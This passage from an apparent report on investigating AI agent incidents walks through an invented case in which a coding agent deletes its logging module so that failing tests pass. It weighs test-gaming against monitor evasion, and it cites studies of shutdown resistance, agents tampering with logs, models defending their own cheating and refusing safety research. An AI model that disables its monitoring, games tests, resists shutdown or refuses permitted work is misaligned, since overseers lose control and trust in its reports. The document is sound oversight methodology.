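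A fix may also stop working without anyone noticing. A clearer instruction that stopped one version from deleting its monitor may not stop the next one, and a monitor tuned to an older model's way of reasoning may miss the same plan when a newer model words it differently. Changes to the surrounding software can have similar effects, as with the DeepSeek model whose refusals disappeared when people ran it without the company's software. A new model version or a change to the surrounding software should therefore reopen the case automatically. Companies should also keep old versions available, because incidents from deleted models can't be investigated any further. OpenAI had deactivated the main model from the Hugging Face attack before METR and Redwood could rerun it.

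### Stating what remains unexplained

The NRC requires power companies to put their uncertainties in writing. Under the guide, an application should describe what the risk model covers, justify anything left out, list the significant assumptions, and explain how the uncertainties affect the result. It should also say whether the change needs extra precautions. The staff expect more justification as the calculated risk gets closer to the limit.

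In the 2026 reports on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI does not say how confident it is in its explanation, while METR and Redwood list the weaknesses in their evidence.

Most of those weaknesses are what the NRC would call known gaps, and listing them is useful because another team could try to fill them. But a reader can't learn from the list how much probability the investigators assign to causes they haven't thought of. Someone who writes that a motive "seemed" likely could think there is a 5% or a 40% chance of another explanation, and a company choosing between remedies needs to know which.

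System cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, would be a good place for this information because people read them when deciding how to use the model. A short entry for each unexplained behaviour would be enough. For the deleted monitoring code, the entry might give a misread instruction as the leading explanation, at 50% to 70%, and leave 10% to 30% for causes nobody has identified. It would explain that this last range is the investigators' judgement because they have no record of past misses. It would also list the version tested, the precautions that don't depend on the explanation, and the observation that would reopen the case.

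Companies have reasons to leave out an "unexplained" entry. It looks bad beside a competitor's confident account, and journalists may report a 10% residual as a 10% chance that the model is scheming. Companies can prevent some of that confusion by stating in the entry that the residual also covers harmless causes. Regulators or outside auditors could also ask every company for the same entry, so that a company that admits uncertainty doesn't look worse than one that never measured it.

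## One invented incident taken through every step

The following incident and all its numbers are invented. A company asks a coding agent to tidy a program by removing unused code and making the files easier to read. Some of the program's automatic tests, which check that it still works, are failing. Late in the session the agent deletes the module that logs its actions, and the tests pass. Nobody notices until the next day, when an engineer opens the log and finds that it stops before the end of the session.

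*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that an investigator needs: activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. The deletion cut off the activity log. The company can investigate only because its servers kept a separate copy of the agent's messages and files, from which engineers can replay the session.

### The list and its starting probabilities

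The investigators write down three possible explanations. The agent may have misread the task and thought the module was unused code. It may have wanted the failing tests to pass, if the module was making them fail. Or it may have wanted to avoid being monitored.

The misreading resembles a real case from July 2026, when some users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that this mostly happened when the model ran without its usual protections. It tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. The wish to pass tests has a parallel in the Hugging Face attack, where Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past a scorer. The wish to avoid monitoring is on the list mainly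 because of the harm it could do.

Gupta and colleagues name four processes that can produce the same alarming behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, acting on a habit that training rewarded (such as "finish the task"), and pursuing a genuine internal goal. The company's list covers all of these except role-play, which falls into the residual along with causes nobody has thought of.

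In 4 of the company's 20 earlier incidents, the cause that investigators finally accepted had not been on their first list, so they give the residual a prior of 0.20. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 44%. They use judgement to divide the other 0.80, giving 0.50 to the misreading, 0.25 to the tests and 0.05 to avoiding monitoring.

### What the deletion shows

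Next, the investigators estimate how probable the deletion was under each explanation. They estimate 0.10 if the agent misread a tidying task, because it could have removed many things besides the logging module. They estimate 0.08 if it wanted the tests to pass, because it could have repaired the code or skipped the tests instead. They estimate 0.30 if it wanted to avoid monitoring, because that would give it the best reason to delete this module, though it might have waited for a better moment.

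They use the leak probability for the residual. To estimate it, they ran similar tidying tasks with clear instructions, no failing tests and nothing to gain from escaping the log, and the agent deleted the logging module in 4 of 100 runs.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the deletion | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the task | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 54% |
| Wanted the tests to pass | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 22% |
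| Wanted to avoid monitoring | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 16% |
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 9% |

(The posteriors add up to 101% because of rounding.) The deletion tripled the probability that the agent wanted to avoid monitoring, but a misreading is still more than three times as likely. If the investigators stopped here, they would probably recommend a clearer instruction.

### Test one: a clear instruction

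The investigators add one line to the session telling the agent not to touch the logging, then replay it. Before the replay, they write down how likely the agent is, under each explanation, to delete the module anyway. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each test only two results, "the deletion persists" and "the deletion stops", and assumes that replaying the unchanged session reliably reproduces the deletion. A real team would replay each version many times and compare the rates.

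They also have to define in advance what counts as a deletion. An agent that leaves the module in place but switches it off has done much the same thing, and a reviewer who counts only missing files would record that the behaviour had stopped. Such choices can change the results. When Gupta and colleagues scored one fixed set of model responses for misalignment in several ways, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which model judged them and how it treated borderline scores.

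If the agent had misread the task, the added line should stop the deletion, so the investigators give a probability of 0.05 that it continues. For an agent that wants the tests to pass, they give 0.50, because it might obey and look for another way to pass them. For an agent that wants to avoid monitoring, they give 0.80 rather than something close to 1, because a direct instruction can change what a model does whatever its aim is. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports on over 600,000 runs with 23 models, in which researchers varied 12 features of a situation, such as whether humans were watching. Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects, although it didn't change what the model stood to gain.

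The agent deletes the module again.

| Explanation | Before test one | Probability that the deletion persists | After test one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the task | 54% | 0.05 | 9% |
| Wanted the tests to pass | 22% | 0.50 | 35% |
| Wanted to avoid monitoring | 16% | 0.80 | 42% |
| Residual | 9% | 0.50 | 14% |

The alarming explanation is now the leading candidate. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that a clearer instruction ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in the shutdown experiments.

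An investigator who had started with only two candidates, confusion and a wish to avoid monitoring, would now put the probability of the second at 83%. That is 41 points higher than with the full table, and since the test and the likelihoods are the same, the whole difference comes from leaving out two rows. A company that read "83%" would reasonably take the agent out of service.

The position of the added line could also have affected the result. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were, to the researchers' surprise, less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. The line's wording matters too. *Propensity Inference* (2026), the paper on the 600,000 runs, used five levels of instruction, from encouraging creativity to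 a detailed ban on misaligned actions. The company's investigators should therefore try the line in both places and in more than one wording before they conclude that the agent understood it and went ahead.

### Test two: no failing tests

For the second test, the investigators restore the original instructions and repair the program so that all its tests pass. An agent that wanted to pass the tests now has no reason to delete the module, whereas one that misread the task or wanted to avoid monitoring has as much reason as before. This follows a standard from Anthropic's research on explanations that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

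The deletion stops.

| Explanation | Before test two | Probability that the deletion stops | After test two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the task | 9% | 0.10 | 2% |
| Wanted the tests to pass | 35% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Wanted to avoid monitoring | 42% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Residual | 14% | 0.40 | 13% |

The probability that the AI wanted to pass the tests has risen from 35% to 75%, and the probability that it wanted to avoid monitoring has fallen from 42% to 10%. The probability of the residual category, "something else", has hardly changed, because the result was about as likely under it as under the listed explanations taken together.

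The four rows also apply only if a single explanation is true. The agent may have wanted the tests to pass and chosen this method partly because it didn't mind losing the log. Under a strict reading, that case belongs in the residual, and a single change may not reveal it. In the whistleblowing case from *Why did my model do that?*, changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden reduced whistleblowing only from 65% to 59%. After the investigators removed several other motives, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%. In the invented incident, the company could check for a second motive by running the test again with the added instruction and the repaired tests together.

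### How far the figures can move

The 75% finding depends on numbers that the investigators mostly chose. The residual's first likelihood, 0.04, is the easiest to doubt because it came from runs without failing tests or odd instructions, and those runs may also have lacked whatever unlisted feature caused the deletion. If the original session contained such a feature, the deletion could have been much more probable. The table gives the final result with this likelihood raised to 0.20, and with other changes made one at a time.

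| Figures used | Wanted the tests to pass | Wanted to avoid monitoring | Residual | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Residual's first likelihood 0.20, not 0.04 | 49% | 7% | 43% | 50% |
| Residual's prior 0.06 | 83% | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| Residual's prior 0.44 | 58% | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Prior for avoiding monitoring 0.10, not 0.05 | 67% | 19% | 12% | 31% |

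The wish to pass the tests ranks first in every row, so the ranking is fairly reliable, but its probability is not. In the second row, that motive is only slightly more likely than something nobody listed.

The last row points to a weakness that the tests did not remove. Multiplying the likelihoods for each explanation shows how much the evidence alone favours one over the other:

Wanted the tests to pass: 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.036

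Wanted to avoid monitoring: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.024

The combined evidence is only 1.5 times as probable under the first motive as under the second. Test two strongly favored the first, but the deletion and test one both favored the second. The final ratio of 7.5 to 1 comes mostly from the priors, which made the first motive five times as probable before anyone looked at the case.

*Forensic science activities*, British government guidance, tells forensic scientists to weigh findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and normally to report a likelihood ratio. *Communicating forensic findings*, from the American standards agency NIST, adds that the expert should assess the value of the findings and leave the choice between the propositions to others. Under this guidance, the investigators would report "1.5 to 1"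 and let the company's managers supply the priors. This is good practice but not enough here, because a ratio between two propositions leaves out the residual. The investigators should report both the ratio and the posteriors, so that a manager who disagrees with a prior can replace it.

The 5% prior is open to dispute. UK AISI found that about half of the variation in unsanctioned behaviour came from strategic factors, such as a conflict between the model's aims and its operators'. The researchers take this as support for the view that earlier alarming cases partly reflected genuine misalignment. They acknowledge that the split would differ with other factors, and that they don't know why a conflict of aims has the effect it does. These findings don't give a prior for one company's agent, but they make 5% look more like a guess than a cautious figure. A prior of 8% would raise the final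 probability that the agent wants to avoid monitoring above 15%.

### Is all of the residual dangerous?

That 15% matters because the company's action threshold is also 15%. If the probability of a cause that calls for restricting the agent is above this, the company will require a person to review each change the agent makes. By the usual threshold formula, the company is treating a missed cause of that kind as between five and six times as bad as restricting a harmless agent. The wish to avoid monitoring has a probability of only 10%, but adding the residual brings the total to 23%, which is enough to justify a restriction.

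Counting the whole residual as dangerous seems unfair to the agent, and it would make a poor permanent rule. Before the investigation began, the wish to avoid monitoring and the residual already had a combined prior of 25%, which would have been enough for the company to restrict the agent after any incident without running a test. The rule would also discourage honest estimates, because a team could avoid triggering a restriction by writing down 2% instead of admitting to a large residual. Investigators would soon learn that their managers prefer the lower figure.

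Published cases also suggest that much of the residual is harmless. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes causes that few people would have listed. In one case, Claude models refused to help with some safety research, such as reducing self-preservation in AI systems. They looked like they were protecting other AIs, but Anthropic found in similar cases that the model may have mistaken the request for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules.

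On the other hand, the residual contains some causes as bad as the one on the list, and ignoring them would be worse than overcounting them. The company can try to estimate their share. Suppose one of the four earlier unlisted causes would have justified a restriction, so that a quarter of the residual starts out dangerous. Suppose also that dangerous unlisted causes have the same test probabilities as a wish to avoid monitoring (0.80 and 0.10), and that harmless ones have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. If the dangerous share is updated after the first test, these average out to the 0.50 and 0.40 that the investigators used for the whole residual.

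Dangerous share after test one: (0.25 × 0.80) ÷ 0.50 = 40%

Dangerous share after test two: (0.40 × 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 10%

Only about one of the residual's 13 points would then be dangerous, and the total favouring a restriction would be 11%, below the threshold.

That calculation depends on what the unlisted dangers are like, which nobody knows. A colleague might suggest that the agent's own edits had broken the tests and that it deleted the log to hide this. Such an agent would also leave the log alone once no tests were failing, because it would have nothing to hide. If the unlisted dangerous causes were of that kind, and the result of test two had a probability of 0.90 under them, the residual would end at 22%, half of it dangerous. The total probability of a dangerous cause would then be 20%, and the agent should be restricted.

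The whole residual is therefore a reasonable upper bound but a bad estimate. If the company would restrict the agent at the upper bound but not at the lower bound, it needs another test, and it can defensibly restrict the agent while the investigators run that test.

A suitable test would separate concealment of any kind from a wish to pass the tests. The investigators could restore the failing tests and tell the agent, truthfully, that a second log outside its reach records everything it does. Deleting the module would no longer hide anything, so an agent with something to conceal should have little reason to do it, while one that wants the tests to pass should delete it as before. If the probability that the deletion persists is 0.90 under the misreading and under the wish to pass the tests, 0.20 under the wish to avoid monitoring and 0.50 under the residual, and the agent does delete the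 module again, the last two explanations fall to a combined 11%. The company could then lift the restriction even if it counted all of the residual as dangerous. If the residual's first likelihood were 0.20, however, the combined figure would still be 34%, and the company would first have to estimate that likelihood more precisely, using more baseline runs that resemble the original session.

### The finding as it should read

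American intelligence analysts work to written rules for reporting uncertain judgements. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, requires them to put the main message first, assess plausible alternatives, separate evidence from assumptions, and name signs that would change the judgement. It also fixes what words of probability mean, so that "likely" stands for 55% to 80% and "roughly even chance" for 45% to 55%. The company's main explanation is "likely" with one figure for the residual and a "roughly even chance" with the other, so the finding should give numbers. ODNI also forbids analysts to put their confidence in a judgement in the same sentence as the probability of an event, because readers confuse the two. A finding that follows these rules might read:

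> The leading explanation is that the agent deleted its logging module to make failing tests pass. We put this at 75%, or at 49% if unlisted causes produce such deletions more often than our baseline runs suggest. The cause may instead be a wish to avoid monitoring (7% to 10%) or something we did not list (13% to 43%). It is very unlikely that the agent misread the task (1% to 2%). The agent deleted the module again after we told it not to touch the logging, but left it alone when no tests were failing. Our evidence favours a wish to pass the tests over a wish to avoid monitoring by only 1.5 to 1. Most of the difference between their probabilities comes from our judgement, before the tests, that the first was five times as probable. Our confidence in these figures is low. The starting figure for unlisted causes comes from 20 earlier incidents, and we chose most of the other figures ourselves.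 We tested one version of the agent on one program and did not look for the cause in its training. Unlisted causes and a wish to avoid monitoring total 23% to 50%, and the company's limit is 15%. Not all unlisted causes would be dangerous, but we can't yet say how many would. The agent should work only under review until we have tested whether it still deletes the module when it knows of a second log. Whatever the cause, the log should move to a machine that the agent can't change. We will reopen the case if the agent disables any log or monitor when no tests are failing, or if the company changes the model.

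The line about training matters because fixing this program may not remove the habit. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation to answer, among other questions, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root cause.

### A bad version of the same finding

> The agent knowingly sabotaged its own oversight. We told it not to touch the logging, and it deleted the module anyway. We considered whether it was confused and ruled that out, which leaves deliberate evasion. An agent trying to evade monitoring would ignore our instruction 80% of the time, so we are 80% certain that evasion was its aim. When we asked the agent, it insisted that the deletion was legitimate, which shows that it is still hiding its motive. We will continue to monitor the situation.

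This version's account of the first test is true, but it leaves out the second test, which cut the probability of evasion from 42% to 10%. It lists only two explanations and arrives at evasion by ruling out the other. It omits the wish to pass the tests, which is now the leading explanation, and has no residual category.

The sentence about 80% reverses a conditional probability. The investigators estimated an 80% chance that an agent trying to avoid monitoring would delete the module again. After test one, the probability that an agent which deleted it again was trying to avoid monitoring was 42%. *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) calls this mistake "transposing the conditionals", which can lead to the prosecutor's fallacy, and compares it to confusing a medical test's sensitivity with the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease.

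The phrase "knowingly sabotaged" assumes the conclusion while describing the event. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals and relied too much on anecdotes. The bad finding has both faults because it attributes a motive to the agent based on one striking session. Gupta and colleagues ask for evidence that matches the kind of claim. The replays can support a claim about what the agent does when someone changes its instructions, but a claim about the process inside the model that produced the deletion would need other evidence.

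The agent's answer to the investigators shows very little. In a cheating case from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 runs when asked at the end of the session. It never did so when shown the same kind of session as somebody else's. Models can evidently defend their own conduct by a standard they wouldn't apply to another's, so an agent might call the deletion legitimate whatever its reason had been. The bad finding also treats the answer as evidence of concealment, although a confession would presumably have counted against the agent too.

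Finally, the bad version gives a manager nothing to act on or check. It doesn't name the agent's version or propose a restriction despite its 80%, and "continue to monitor" sets no condition for reopening the case. A reassuring version could fail in the same ways. If the investigators wrote that the agent "was only trying to get the tests to pass", they would leave out the 10%, the residual, and the fact that it deleted the module after they told it not to.
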